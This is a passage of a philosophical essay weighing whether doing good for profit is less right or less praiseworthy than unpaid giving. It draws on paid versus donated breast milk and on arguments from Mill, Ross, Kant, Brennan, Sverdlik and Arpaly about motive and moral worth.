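# Doing good for profit and doing good for its own sake

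## The question and its terms

Money motivates much of the good people do for strangers. Farmers feed people they will never meet, plumbers keep strangers' houses dry, and drug companies sell medicines that keep some people alive. Most of this would stop if nobody paid for it. Philosophers and economists have long argued about how to judge this. On one view, profit is a proper way to get good done, and often the best one available. On another, it is a poor substitute for doing good for its own sake. In *Beneficence Beyond Charity*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2025) defends ordinary earning as a way of giving. He is arguing against what he takes to be a common presumption that people meet their duty to help strangers mainly by volunteering or donating.

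Breast milk offers an unusually clean comparison. Hospitals feed donor milk to premature infants whose own mothers cannot supply enough. Suppose two women each have a freezer full of milk that their own babies do not need. The seller sends hers to a company that pays her by volume, and the donor gives hers to a nonprofit milk bank for nothing. Suppose also that the milk is equally good and goes to equally needy infants. Both arrangements exist. In *Comparison between the for‐profit human milk industry and nonprofit human milk banking*, Shenker, Linden and colleagues (2023) compared six milk companies with six nonprofit banks. Four of the companies paid mothers by volume, while the nonprofit banks paid nothing, apart from covering travel or storage bags in some cases.

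People who argue about such a pair tend to run several questions together:

- Is selling the milk any less right than giving it? The infant gets the same feed either way, so anyone who answers yes has to find the fault somewhere other than in the result.
- Does the seller deserve less praise? This is about the woman and her reasons.
- Does payment reliably produce good? It may draw out milk that would otherwise go down the sink. It may also give a seller a reason to water the milk down.
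- Does payment damage other motives? The donor may feel differently about her freezer once she learns that the woman next door gets a cheque. Shenker and colleagues list a loss of donors to the nonprofit banks among the potential harms of the trade, but they surveyed people who run nonprofit banks and did not measure any such loss.
- What happens to good acts that nobody pays for? Some mothers produce far too much milk, at some risk to their health, and need help to bring the supply down. A company that buys milk has no incentive to give that help.
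- May a society rely on payment? Canada forbids the sale of any body part or fluid, so Canadian donors never receive money for their milk, as Unger and O'Connor (2024) report in *Review of current best practices for human milk banking*. Unpaid giving has costs of its own, though. *Food security for infants and young children*, a paper on breastfeeding policy, sets the worry about exploiting sellers beside the fact that society expects mothers to breastfeed with no recompense for their time and labour.

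Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Even if the seller acted as rightly as the donor, because she was honest, her milk was clean and a baby is better off, she may still deserve less praise, since she might have poured the milk away if the company had offered nothing. Paying mothers may also still be a bad policy. *Perception of donor breast milk and determinants of its acceptability among mothers*, a study from south-east Nigeria, cites an earlier finding by Bloom that 73 of 4,935 milk donations, about 1.5 per cent, were rejected for adulteration, and that dilution was more common among donors who wanted money. This is some reason not to pay by volume, but it is no reason to fault a seller who added no water.

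The inference fails in the other direction too. A hospital manager may feel sure that the woman who donates her milk is better than the woman who sells it, and still have to decide whether to buy, because there is not enough donated milk. Shenker and colleagues estimate that more than 500,000 extremely premature infants worldwide have no access to donor milk.

### Profit, wages and self-interest

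Profit is the money left over once a seller has met her costs, so a seller can charge a price without making a profit. In 2006 the Mothers Milk Bank at Austin, in Texas, charged a processing fee of $3.25 an ounce, according to *The milk of human kindness*, an account of the bank. The fee did not cover the cost of screening, pasteurising and shipping, and gifts and grants made up the difference. Donors can also be paid without making a profit. Unger and O'Connor note that Austria and Norway reimburse milk donors for their expenses. The World Health Organization recommends "financial neutrality" for people who provide blood and other biological material for medical use, meaning they should end up neither richer nor poorer for it.

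Wages also differ from profit. In *Of the Component Parts of the Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) argued that profit is not just another name for the wage of whoever runs the business. He imagined two workshops, each employing twenty workmen at £15 a year, or £300 in total. The first uses £700 of coarse materials a year and the second £7,000 of fine ones. If the usual return is ten per cent on wages and materials together, the first owner expects about £100 a year and the second about £730. Yet both owners do much the same supervising, or leave nearly all of it to a clerk. On Smith's account, profit depends on how much capital the owner has put at risk, while wages depend on the labour, its hardship and its skill.

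Smith also noticed that in ordinary speech people confuse wages with profit when one person earns both. A gardener who works his own plot thinks of everything it brings in as wages for his labour, though part of it is rent and part is profit. The milk seller is a little like that gardener. Most of what she receives is pay for pumping, cleaning and storing the milk, while the company's investors earn profit in Smith's sense.

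But the moral complaint about acting for gain applies to the seller as well as the investors, so the term "profit motive" has to cover both. A person or firm has a profit motive when it acts to gain money beyond its costs. The seller has one if she wants more than the price of her storage bags. Smith's distinction still matters for arguments based on what profit does in a market, because a firm's surplus depends on what its customers will pay. A nurse on a fixed salary also works for money, but her pay does not go up when a patient recovers.

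The profit motive is narrower than self-interest. In an essay for Chicago Booth, John Paul Rollert describes self-interest as Adam Smith understood it, as many competing motives, including security, power, pride in finished work, the esteem of others, friendship and rest. Someone can pursue most of these without earning money. In a small study that Unger and O'Connor summarise, twelve milk donors described helping others and also feeling proud of it. A donor who gave in order to feel proud acted from self-interest, even though she was unpaid. The seller may want the money for her brother's rent. Whether either woman is selfish depends on why she wants the money or the esteem, and on how much she also cares about the infant.

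### Incentives, motives and the warm glow

An incentive is a reward or penalty that someone attaches to an act to change how often people do it. It comes from outside, whereas a motive belongs to the person who acts. Milk companies can use penalties as well as rewards. A provider who misses the minimum volume may have to pay for the courier herself, according to Shenker and colleagues. A woman who would have sent the milk anyway could agree to those terms without being influenced by them. She would face a money incentive but not act from a profit motive.

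Incentives may even matter most where the profit motive is weak. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whom Rollert discusses, held that firms need financial incentives because people care about things other than money. A manager may enjoy a handsome office or like buying supplies from friends, and tying her pay to the firm's performance gives her a reason to limit such spending.

A motive is intrinsic when a person wants to do an act for what it is or for the good it does, with no separate reward in view. It is extrinsic when she wants to do the act for a separate reward, such as money or reputation. Psychologists draw this line in another place, which can confuse anyone who reads both literatures. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, also say that intrinsically motivated people do things "for their own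 sake", but they mean for interest and enjoyment. Play is their model case. They class everything else as extrinsic and sort it by how far the person has made the reason her own:

- external regulation, where rewards or punishments from outside drive the behaviour;
- introjected regulation, where she acts to protect her self-esteem or to avoid guilt and shame;
- identified regulation, where she endorses the value of the activity;
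- integrated regulation, where that value also fits with the rest of what she cares about.

So if a woman finds pumping tedious but does it because she thinks it worthwhile, her motive is extrinsic in their vocabulary but intrinsic in the wider sense. The wider sense suits a dispute about doing good, because the worry is that payment will weaken the belief that the milk is worth giving, rather than make pumping less enjoyable. An experiment in which rewards put people off an amusing puzzle is only indirect evidence about whether payment weakens that belief.

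Economists use "warm glow" for the satisfaction a giver gets from her own gift, apart from the good it does. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) built warm glow into a formal model because the older model of charity fitted the facts badly. In the new model, *x* is what a person keeps for herself, *G* is the total a charity receives from everybody, and *g* is her own gift. A pure altruist cares only about *x* and *G*. An impure altruist has the utility function *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*), so her own gift matters to her both because it adds to the total and because it is hers.

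The two models predict different responses when the government taxes a donor one dollar and gives it to her charity. A pure altruist cuts her gift by exactly a dollar, which leaves her with the same amount to spend and the charity with the same total. Those are the only things she cares about. An impure altruist also enjoys giving the money herself, and the tax doesn't replace that enjoyment, so she cuts her gift by less than a dollar. Field studies had found that donors cut their gifts by much less than the pure model predicts.

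*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) estimates the strength of the warm-glow motive from an experiment that paired each participant with a child whose home a fire had badly damaged. Participants could give money for the Red Cross to buy the child books, and the experimenters were the only other source of money for those books. When the experimenters shifted money from the participant's budget to the books, participants cut their own gifts by 97 cents for each dollar shifted if the experimenters were contributing little, and by 82 cents if they were contributing a lot. Based on these and related measurements, the paper estimates that the warm-glow motive was, on average, less than one-twentieth as strong as the altruistic one. About nine per cent of participants gave for the warm glow alone.

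This is decent evidence that some people give mainly because they want the recipient to have the thing, though the authors say it does not apply to all giving. One child with no other benefactor is close to the best case for altruism, and their theory implies that the warm glow matters more when other people give more, as they usually do to a large charity.

Feeling pleased about a gift does not make the pleasure the reason for giving it. The milk donor may be glad that a baby is feeding well because she wanted the baby to feed well. If she had not cared about that, she would have had little to be glad about. Her motive becomes extrinsic only when she donates in order to feel glad.

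### Two readings of "for its own sake"

Doing good for its own sake can mean doing it because the act is right or because of the person it helps. If someone keeps asking an unpaid donor why she gives, her final answer may be "because one ought to" or "because there is a baby who needs it".

The two reasons usually lead to the same act, but not always. Suppose a donor concludes that after six months she has done all that duty requires. If she was donating out of duty, she can stop with a clear conscience, but if she was donating for the babies' sake, she still has a reason to continue for as long as they are hungry. Or suppose she is exhausted and, for a week, feels no sympathy for strangers' babies. She would then keep donating milk only if she were acting from duty.

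Critics of the profit motive adopt one reading or the other, and their complaint depends on which. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen focused on the person helped. His ideal is a community in which I serve you "because you need or want my service" and not for what I can get in return. *On the value of being a producer* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes this ideal in order to dispute it. By Cohen's standard, a profit-seeker lacks concern for the other person. Someone who puts duty first would say that she lacks respect for what is right, and could say the same of a donor moved only by tenderness.

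On either reading, a person who takes money may still have the better motive. Ryan and Deci observe that people do most things from several motives at once, and on the blog post's interpretation, even Cohen allows some self-interest alongside the wish to serve. The seller may want the cheque and also want the infant to live. Much then depends on what she would have done with only one of those motives.

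The writers often cited in this dispute address different parts of it. Aristotle held that a person of good character does brave and generous things for the sake of what is fine, or roughly noble, in them. Bernard Mandeville's *The Fable of the Bees* scandalised readers in the early eighteenth century by suggesting that private vices such as greed bring public benefits. Smith disliked Mandeville's picture of human nature but agreed that people who look after their own concerns often make others richer. Immanuel Kant, in 1785, described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business, and denied that such honesty has moral worth. John Stuart Mill, in 1861, held that whoever saves a drowning man does what is right, even if he does it in the hope of payment.

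## Whether a profit motive can make a good act wrong

Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, held that "actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". By this test, a person's motive doesn't affect whether an act is right. Someone who saves a drowning man acts rightly even if he does it in "the hope of being paid for his trouble". His motive affects what we should think of him, but it doesn't make the rescue better or worse. Mill also held that a good motive doesn't excuse a bad act. A man who betrays a friend's trust commits a crime, even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more.

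Mill thought that 99% of what people do comes from motives other than duty, and he had no objection as long as the act breaks no duty. As with the paid rescuer, the milk seller's wish to be paid does not make the sale wrong.

About thirty years earlier, the legal philosopher John Austin had applied the same idea to ordinary work. In *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, Sverdlik recounts Austin's example of a man who digs or spins "to put money in his purse". The man adds to the goods that people can use, so his work passes the test of utility even though he does not do it for the general good.

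Mill did not explain why he thought motives are irrelevant to rightness. Sverdlik tentatively attributes to him the argument that a utilitarian judges an act by its consequences, and a motive cannot be one of them because it is a cause of the act. Once the rescuer is in the water, his reason for jumping in cannot change how much good the rescue does.

### The tyrant who saves his enemy

The Reverend J. Llewellyn Davies objected with a case of his own. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant saves him from drowning in order to torture him. Davies doubted that anyone should call this rescue morally right.

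In a footnote to a later edition, Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. An intention is "what the agent wills to do", and a motive is "the feeling which makes him will so to do". The tyrant wills a rescue followed by torture, so he does a different act from the ordinary rescuer, and a far worse one than leaving the man to drown. According to Mill, the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, so a motive affects the act's morality only if it changes the act.

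Intention and motive are easy to tell apart in simple cases. A man who burns down a house for the insurance money and a man who burns one down out of spite have the same intention but different motives. A man who strikes a match to light his pipe has a different intention from both, though his hand moves in the same way.

It is harder to say where an intention stops. The tyrant plans to torture the man after rescuing him, and Mill counted the rescue and the torture as one act. But the paid rescuer also plans to collect his money after the rescue. If the torture is part of what the tyrant wills to do, then collecting the reward is part of what the rescuer wills to do, and the hope of payment looks like part of his intention as well as his motive.

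Mill's conclusion still holds, though not quite for the reason he gave. The tyrant's act is wrong because torture is wrong. Accepting a reward is not wrong, so counting it as part of the rescuer's act doesn't make that act wrong. But the way he plans to get the money can. Suppose he treads water just out of reach until the drowning man promises him his house. He is then using the threat of death to get what he wants, which would be wrong even if he meant to give the house to an orphanage.

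The footnote has another difficulty. Suppose the tyrant dies on the beach and his enemy walks free. The rescue did only good, yet Mill would apparently have to condemn it because of what the tyrant intended. That fits badly with a test based on happiness, unless the test counts the results one could have expected when the tyrant acted. *Mill's Puzzling Footnote* (Dancy, 2000) discusses several possible readings of the footnote, and Sverdlik finds the footnote less persuasive than Mill's original text.

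### A duty to help, whatever the motive

The philosopher W. D. Ross rejected utilitarianism but agreed with Mill about motives. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he described several "prima facie" duties, meaning considerations that make an act our duty unless something weightier counts against it. One of them is beneficence, which rests on the mere fact that there are others whose condition we can improve. Ross chose this word over "benevolence" to stress that our duty is "to do certain things, and not to do them from certain motives".

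Ross considered people such as a debtor who pays only because he fears the law. He thought the debtor does the right act but doesn't deserve moral admiration for it. One of his arguments starts from the principle that if I ought to do something, I must be able to do it. I can decide to pay a debt, but I can't decide to have a certain motive at a moment's notice, and at most I can cultivate it for the future.

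Ross also argued that a duty to act from a sense of duty leads to an infinite regress. Suppose it is my duty to pay a debt from a sense of duty. I must then be moved by the thought "it is my duty to pay the debt". But that thought is wrong, because my duty is not simply to pay. If I correct it to "it is my duty to pay the debt from a sense of duty", the same problem arises for the sense of duty mentioned in the new thought, and so on.

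In *The Right and the Morally Good*, Crisp finds gaps in both arguments. Some people already have the better motive, and Ross has not shown that they have no duty to act from it. Crisp answers the regress argument by saying that a person need not have the full account of her duty in mind when she acts. One could consistently hold that people ought to help others out of concern for them and that they shouldn't think about that requirement while they help.

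These replies weaken Ross's claim that motives are never part of our duty, but they don't help a critic of profit much. A milk seller who feels no concern for strangers' babies and wants only the money cannot produce concern by deciding to. She could give the milk away, but giving it away would not make her care more. If helping without concern were wrong, she would have to keep the milk in her freezer until she felt some, and meanwhile an infant might go without.

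Brennan's defence of ordinary earning builds on Ross. He calls an act beneficent if one can reasonably expect it to help others, and a person benevolent if she wants to help them. His character Betty Benevolence has nothing but good will, but her acts are not beneficent because she is wrong about how everything works. She pours water on a drowning toddler's face to help him float, and petrol on a burning man to put out the flames. Captain Hammer spends his days saving people for fame, fortune and sex. He is not benevolent, but his acts are beneficent, and a drowning person would prefer his help to Betty's.

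Brennan then imagines a genie who offers to do one of three things. He can give $100 to a charity or volunteer for an hour, either of which does $120 of good for others, or he can work in a factory for an hour, which does $150 of good. A person who cared only about helping would choose the factory. Now suppose the factory pays the genie $140 for his hour and he gives her the money. Brennan thinks she has no reason to like the choice less, and some reason to like it more, because she can use the money to help again. He grants that a sociopath would also choose the paid hour.

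Brennan's comparison works only if the $150 is what other people gain after paying the woman's $140 wage. If the work is worth $150 to them before they pay for it, they end up only $10 better off, and she would have to pass on $110 of the wage to do as much for others as the hour of volunteering. The paid hour helps people either way, though, which is enough for his main point. As he says, a gift to a local food pantry may do less good than the same gift to a charity that prevents blindness, but it is still beneficent.

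Brennan argues that sacrifice is neither sufficient nor necessary for beneficence, though some readers will feel that real help requires it. In one of Brennan's examples, Sandy Self-Sacrifice piles up all her money and burns it while singing about love. She makes a large sacrifice but helps nobody. In another, Helpful Harry enjoys helping so much that he would be happier than anyone even if he gave away all his income and both kidneys and had to live on dialysis. He can't make a sacrifice, because every gift leaves him better off, but he certainly helps. Brennan adds that if God repays good deeds in heaven with more than the helper gave up, a rule that help must involve a net loss would make beneficence impossible for anyone who knew this.

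This seems right about beneficence, although what a person gives up may still be a sign of how much she cares. But a beneficent act can be wrong. Ross held that the duty not to injure people is generally more binding than the duty to help them, and that we may not normally steal from one person to give alms to another. He would not need to mention a seller's motive to condemn her for watering down her milk.

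### When the motive is part of the help

In *Motive and Rightness* (2011), Sverdlik argues that the motive sometimes makes the difference between a right act and a wrong one. Van Zyl (2012) notes in a review of the book that many prominent philosophers disagree, siding with Mill and Ross. Sverdlik defines a motive as the ultimate desire that explains why the agent acted, or why the act had some particular feature. In one of his examples, a person refuses to shake someone's hand out of racism, when refusing for another reason might have been permissible.

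Sverdlik is a consequentialist, so he needs to show how a motive can alter an act's consequences. In one of his cases, two teenagers are each expected to visit their grandmother. One loves playing cards with her. If she visits, she and her grandmother each gain 10 units of happiness, for a total of 20. If she stays away, she gains 10 units doing something else and her grandmother loses 5, for a total of 5. The other teenager finds the games dull and goes only because she thinks she ought to. Her grandmother can tell, and they each lose 5 units, for a total of minus 10. Staying away would again produce a total of 5. So the first teenager acts rightly by visiting, and the second acts wrongly.

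The girl who goes for her own enjoyment is the one who acts rightly, so this case does not count against self-interest. It does show that some help consists partly in the helper's attitude. Sverdlik draws on T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), which discusses the "meaning" that an agent's reasons give an act for other people. For example, a girl who is asked to the end-of-year dance may want to know whether the boy likes her or just wants to mix with her popular friends. Scanlon thinks that an agent's reasons do not usually affect whether an act is permissible, but he makes an exception for discrimination. An employer with two equally good applicants may turn down either of them, but not out of racial hostility. On Scanlon's account, such motives help to sustain a practice that publicly marks a group as inferior.

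According to Pendergraft's review of *Motive and Rightness*, Sverdlik suggests that the desire for money might make consensual sex wrong when it would otherwise be permissible. Pendergraft finds this puzzling. Racism and malice seem bad in themselves, but wanting money seems neutral, and it is unclear how a neutral motive could make a permissible act wrong. He also points out that Sverdlik's theory gives no reason to object to a racist motive that the agent conceals perfectly, because such a motive affects no one. Sverdlik accepts that this is a drawback.

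The theory probably covers some profit-seekers, such as a nephew who visits his lonely aunt every week to secure a place in her will. If she realises why he comes, the visits may hurt her more than they cheer her up. If she never realises, he is still deceiving her, and one can object to the deception without appealing to his motive. But a premature infant does not know why someone supplied the milk, and most people with a burst pipe don't much mind why the plumber came. Sverdlik limits his claim to a few kinds of personal gesture and still agrees with Mill about the drowning man.

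### Not praised, or not justified?

A more sweeping argument does without special cases. It aims to show that the moral outlooks most familiar in the West leave business profit with no moral justification at all:

1. Christians, Kantians and utilitarians all deny that an agent's own advantage is what makes an act morally good.
2. Someone who acts from a profit motive acts for her own advantage.
3. So none of these outlooks gives moral approval to seeking profit as such.
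4. If a moral outlook does not approve of an aim, it does not justify it.
5. So none of them justifies business profit, though they may justify some of the ways in which a business earns it.

The first premise has some support. In Luke's gospel, Jesus tells his followers they earn no credit for loving those who love them back. Kant saw no moral worth in a shopkeeper's honesty when the motive is profit. Mill wanted people to be impartial between their own happiness and everyone else's. Companies often act as if they accept the argument, too. When they want to show they are good, they tend to publicise their donations and their employees' volunteering rather than their earnings.

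The fourth premise is the weak one. Sverdlik sorts acts into the obligatory, the wrong, and the merely permissible. Many everyday acts are merely permissible. Nobody praises a man for eating his lunch, and he needs no justification beyond the absence of a good objection. Similarly, Kant's shopkeeper does what duty requires when he charges a fair price, even if he earns no moral credit for it, and Kant did not conclude that he should stop trading. As Crisp notes, Kant even allowed that people should further their own happiness, provided they do so from duty.

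Utilitarians have even less reason to accept the argument, because they count the shopkeeper's happiness as much as anyone else's. They also distinguish the standard they use to judge acts from the motives they want people to have. Sverdlik quotes Austin's view that utility "imperiously demands" that ordinary people commonly attend to their own interests, because they understand other people's interests so poorly. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought that if people produce more happiness by often acting from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

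A defender of the argument can correctly reply that permitting something is not the same as approving of it, but then "justify" has two possible meanings. If justifying profit means showing that seeking it is not wrong, the argument fails. If it means showing that private gain is a noble aim, the conclusion may well be true of Kant and the Gospels, but it is not a reason for anyone to stop trading.

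These traditions do make severe demands about money. Jesus told a rich man to sell his possessions and give to the poor. Peter Singer has argued that well-off people should keep giving until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others. But these demands concern what people keep, and they apply to a salary or an inheritance as much as to profit.

### What the agent will do next

Mill said that a motive matters to how we judge a person, especially when it reveals a "bent of character" from which useful or hurtful acts are likely to follow. His remark also bears on what to expect of people. Sverdlik points out that a motive continues to shape an act after it has begun, because it gives the agent a goal and she keeps adjusting what she does to reach it. Someone who kills for revenge may leave the victim's wallet behind, while someone who kills for money will take it.

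A profit motive may make no difference to what happens as long as the profitable course is also the helpful one. It can matter when the two conflict, as when a woman selling her breast milk is a few ounces short of the company's minimum or has taken a medicine that she ought to report. If she wants only the cheque, she has a reason to add water or keep quiet, whereas caring about the infant as well would give her a reason not to. Adding water is wrong, and it would be just as wrong if she did it to avoid an embarrassing phone call.

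Sometimes a profit motive that leads someone to abandon a good act also makes it wrong to have started. Suppose two strong swimmers on a beach see a man in trouble. One hopes for a reward and sets off at once, so the other stays behind. Halfway out, the first swimmer recognises the drowning man, remembers that he has no money, and turns back. Turning back is wrong. If he knew from the start that he would abandon a man who couldn't pay, it was also wrong to set off without telling the other swimmer, who would have gone all the way. Mill could say that the first swimmer's intention was different from the beginning, because he only meant to save someone who could pay. But his wish for money gave him that intention.

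## Whether doing good for profit earns moral credit

An act can be right and still earn the person who does it little moral credit. Kant's shopkeeper is the usual example. In the *Groundwork*, a short book on the basis of morality, Kant says that a shopkeeper has a duty not to overcharge an inexperienced customer, and that where there is a lot of trade, a prudent merchant charges everybody the same fixed price. But Kant says this does not show that the merchant acts from duty or from principles of honesty, because "his own advantage required it". *Do Your Duty*, a teaching essay on Kant from God and the Good Life, includes the passage.

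Kant distinguishes between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices acts in accordance with duty, so he does nothing wrong, but his action has no moral worth if he does it for the sake of his trade.

Kant is just as strict about kindness. Some people enjoy spreading joy and help others with no thought of gain. Kant calls their help "proper and amiable", but says that it has no true moral worth, because it comes from inclination. He then imagines that such a man loses all sympathy through grief, but overcomes his indifference and helps simply because he ought to. Only then does his help have moral worth. Kant's view therefore doesn't support the idea that unpaid giving is automatically morally better than paid work. A woman who donates her milk because she feels sorry for hungry infants may deserve "praise and encouragement", but on Kant's view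 her gift has no more moral worth than the shopkeeper's prices.

### Right by accident

In *Moral Worth* (2002), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly defines the moral worth of an act as the extent to which the agent deserves moral praise or blame for it. Suppose two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged her to. The two gifts are equally good acts, but the donors do not deserve equal praise. Mill could agree, since he thought motives matter to how we judge a person. Arpaly also distinguishes the praise people deserve from the praise we should give them. It may make sense to praise a company that funds a vaccine to cut its tax bill, if the praise gets more vaccines funded, even though nobody at the company deserves it.

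Almost everyone who writes about moral worth accepts that nobody earns credit for doing the right thing by accident. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, give the example of a professor who grants her students generous extensions during a pandemic because she wants good end-of-term evaluations. Granting the extensions is right, but the same wish could easily have led her to inflate grades or cancel classes. Kant seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote that, without a moral ground, an act's conformity with the moral law is "only very contingent and precarious".

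If that were the whole problem, a defender of profit would have a good answer. One could arrange things so that the professor or the shopkeeper never gains by doing wrong, and then it would be no accident that they do right. Arpaly argues that this would not help:

1. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit deserves no particular praise for his fair prices, because it seems an accident that he does the right thing.
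2. One might explain this by saying that the profit motive does not reliably lead people to do right.
3. But imagine a world where an invisible hand makes profit-seeking reliably produce right acts, and put the shopkeeper there.
4. It still seems an accident, in the sense that matters for praise, that he does the right thing.
5. So the accident is not a matter of unreliability. The shopkeeper's reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right.

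Arpaly compares a person who does good for profit to someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal. This reader has chosen a superb novel, but not for its literary merit. Even if he lived in a town where every scandalous book happened to be a masterpiece, and so read only masterpieces, his taste would be no better.

For the fourth step, Arpaly only needs the judgement about praise, and there she seems to be right, even though in ordinary English something that happens every time is not an accident. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, agrees with her and finds Kant's talk of precariousness potentially misleading for this reason. Customers in the invisible-hand world could trust the shopkeeper completely, as they trust a good lock. If anyone there deserved credit for the honest prices, it might be whoever set up the incentives, provided they did it for a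 decent reason.

Generous people can also do right by accident. In Singh's example, Dora goes to a concert because she has been misled into thinking the proceeds will go to charity. Going is the right thing to do because she promised a friend she would be there, but she has forgotten the promise. Her motive reflects well on her, though she deserves no credit for keeping her promise.

### Acting because it is right, or because of what makes it right

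Philosophers disagree about which motives earn a person moral credit for doing the right thing. On the rightness account, she must do the act because it is right. Barbara Herman, a Kantian, requires an interest in the rightness of one's actions. Paulina Sliwa requires that the person care about doing what is right and know that her act is right. Zoë Johnson King requires that the person do the right thing deliberately, which she can do without being certain that she has succeeded. One reason to require more than kindness is that kindness can lead people to assist in wrongdoing. In Herman's example, a person sees someone struggling with a heavy painting, helps out of sympathy, and so helps an art thief.

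On the right-making account, an agent earns moral credit only if she responds to the features that make her act right, such as its relieving someone's pain. She doesn't have to think of them as moral reasons. Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend versions of this account. Arpaly adds that, other things being equal, the deeper the concern that led a person to act, the more praise she deserves.

Arpaly tests the rightness account on Ron, a Jewish extremist who sees nothing generally immoral in killing people but believes it is wrong for a Jew to kill a fellow Jew. He badly wants to kill Tamara, and holds back only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron deserves no praise for this, since Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her. The right-making account explains this easily, but the rightness account needs an addition. Sliwa's knowledge requirement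 may be enough, because a belief that rests on a racist premise arguably isn't knowledge even when it happens to be true. Singh replies that the right-making account could add a knowledge requirement too, so the requirement gives no special support to the rightness account.

Huckleberry Finn poses a different problem for the rightness account. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong because it is stealing from Jim's owner. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, so he can't bring himself to turn Jim in. He acts for the reason that makes his act right without knowing that it is right, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise. Johnson King replies that Huck's concern for Jim is a praiseworthy trait, but that he still does the right thing by accident. This is hard to accept, given how closely his concern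 for Jim is tied to what is wrong with slavery. Portmore, in *Moral Worth Requires a Fundamental Concern for What Ultimately Matters*, thinks we need to know more about Huck. If he would have helped Jim even knowing that Jim planned to murder several children, then it was only luck that he did the right thing.

Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, and that caring only about doing what one believes to be right is "a fetish or moral vice". Parents might well be disturbed to learn that the man who pulled their child from a river was thinking only of his duty. But the objection is much weaker against someone who cares about the child and also wants to do right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, many of Kant's defenders read him as saying that a good person treats duty as a sufficient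 reason to act and may have plenty of warm feelings as well.

A concern for rightness can even be useful. Singh describes Anna, who tells her friend a painful truth because she cares about honesty and not at all about the friend's feelings. Honesty is the right choice this time, but Anna chose correctly partly by luck, because she never weighed it against anything.

A milk seller who wants only the money earns no credit on either account. The accounts differ about sellers with other motives. Suppose a woman sells her milk because an infant needs it and she can't afford to send it for free, but she grew up believing that selling one's milk is shameful and wrong. On the right-making account she deserves praise, just as Huck does, whereas Johnson King would have to say that she does right by accident. A seller who feels nothing for strangers' babies but thinks she ought to send her milk where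 it will do some good fares better on the rightness account.

Business makes the right-making account harder to apply, because a good shopkeeper thinks about other people's needs all day. He notices that one customer can't reach the top shelf and that another can't read small print. These facts make it right to help them, so he may seem to be responding to moral reasons. But Markovits counts only noninstrumental motives. On this view, the shopkeeper deserves no credit if he moves the tins to a lower shelf only because customers buy more when they can reach them. He may not know whether that is his only reason, since after thirty years of looking after customers he has probably become fond of some of them.

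### Can both motives count?

Several recent philosophers have tried to combine or replace the two accounts. Singh proposes that a right act has moral worth when the agent does it for sufficient moral reasons "as such". For example, an infant's hunger moves the donor because she thinks it bears on what she ought to do.

Tal and Tierney reach a similar view by thinking about blame. In their examples, three people reveal a friend's secret, knowing that this is wrong. Cecile does it to be the centre of attention. Sebastian does it to humiliate the friend. Isabelle wants attention, like Cecile, but she also wants to do something wrong. Sebastian and Isabelle seem worse than Cecile, Sebastian because of what he wants for his friend and Isabelle because of her attitude to wrongdoing itself. Tal and Tierney argue that if both kinds of motive can increase blame, both can probably affect credit.

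Portmore uses a case about two surgeons to reject both accounts. A patient will die unless one surgeon cuts and the other stitches. Both want him dead, and each has decided to go golfing whatever the other does. He would die in agony if only one of them operated, so each is right to stay away, given what the other will do. Either surgeon could stay away because it is right, or for the reasons that make it right, and still deserve no credit. Portmore concludes that people earn credit by caring about what ultimately matters, which here includes the patient.

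In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues against combining the accounts. The paper starts from the thought that a motive good enough to earn credit should also excuse an honest mistake. So if wanting to do right earns credit, someone who does wrong while honestly believing it to be right is not to blame. Arpaly thinks moral mistakes must then work like factual ones. A woman who gives a man poison, honestly thinking it is a vitamin pill, is not to blame. If she gives him a vitamin pill thinking it is poison, she deserves no credit. By the same reasoning, a person who does right while believing it to be wrong, as Huck does, deserves no credit. Anyone who wants to praise Huck must therefore deny that wanting to do right earns credit.

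The comparison with factual mistakes is the most doubtful step. Someone who hands a man what she believes is poison shows that she doesn't care whether he lives, while Huck shows that he cares about Jim. Arpaly answers that if moral ignorance doesn't work the same way as factual ignorance, it is unclear what people mean by calling it an excuse.

A person who does good only for money gets no credit, whoever is right about Huck. Portmore gives none to a rescuer who saves a drowning child only because he expects a reward. Arpaly considers partial credit, but does not extend it to the grocer. She imagines cheering up a sad student by telling him, truthfully, that someone liked his work, though she would have said it even if it were false. She thinks it would be harsh to give herself no credit at all, because concern for another person's welfare is connected to rightness in a way that profit is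 not.

### The doctor who wants both the fee and the recovery

Most people who do good for money also have other motives. Suppose a doctor treats a patient both for the fee and because she wants him to get better. How much moral credit does she deserve?

A natural test of whether a doctor deserves moral credit for treating a patient is whether she would have done it without the fee, but this test can be too strict or too generous. Arpaly describes a student who has always wanted to study calculus but doubted her ability, and who signs up only because the course is one way to meet a degree requirement. It would still be unfair to treat her like a classmate who had to be forced to take it. Similarly, a doctor may have wanted to heal people since childhood but be unable to work for free because she has rent to pay. The test can be too generous when a doctor who would gladly have worked for free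 is, on a particular afternoon, thinking only about the money.

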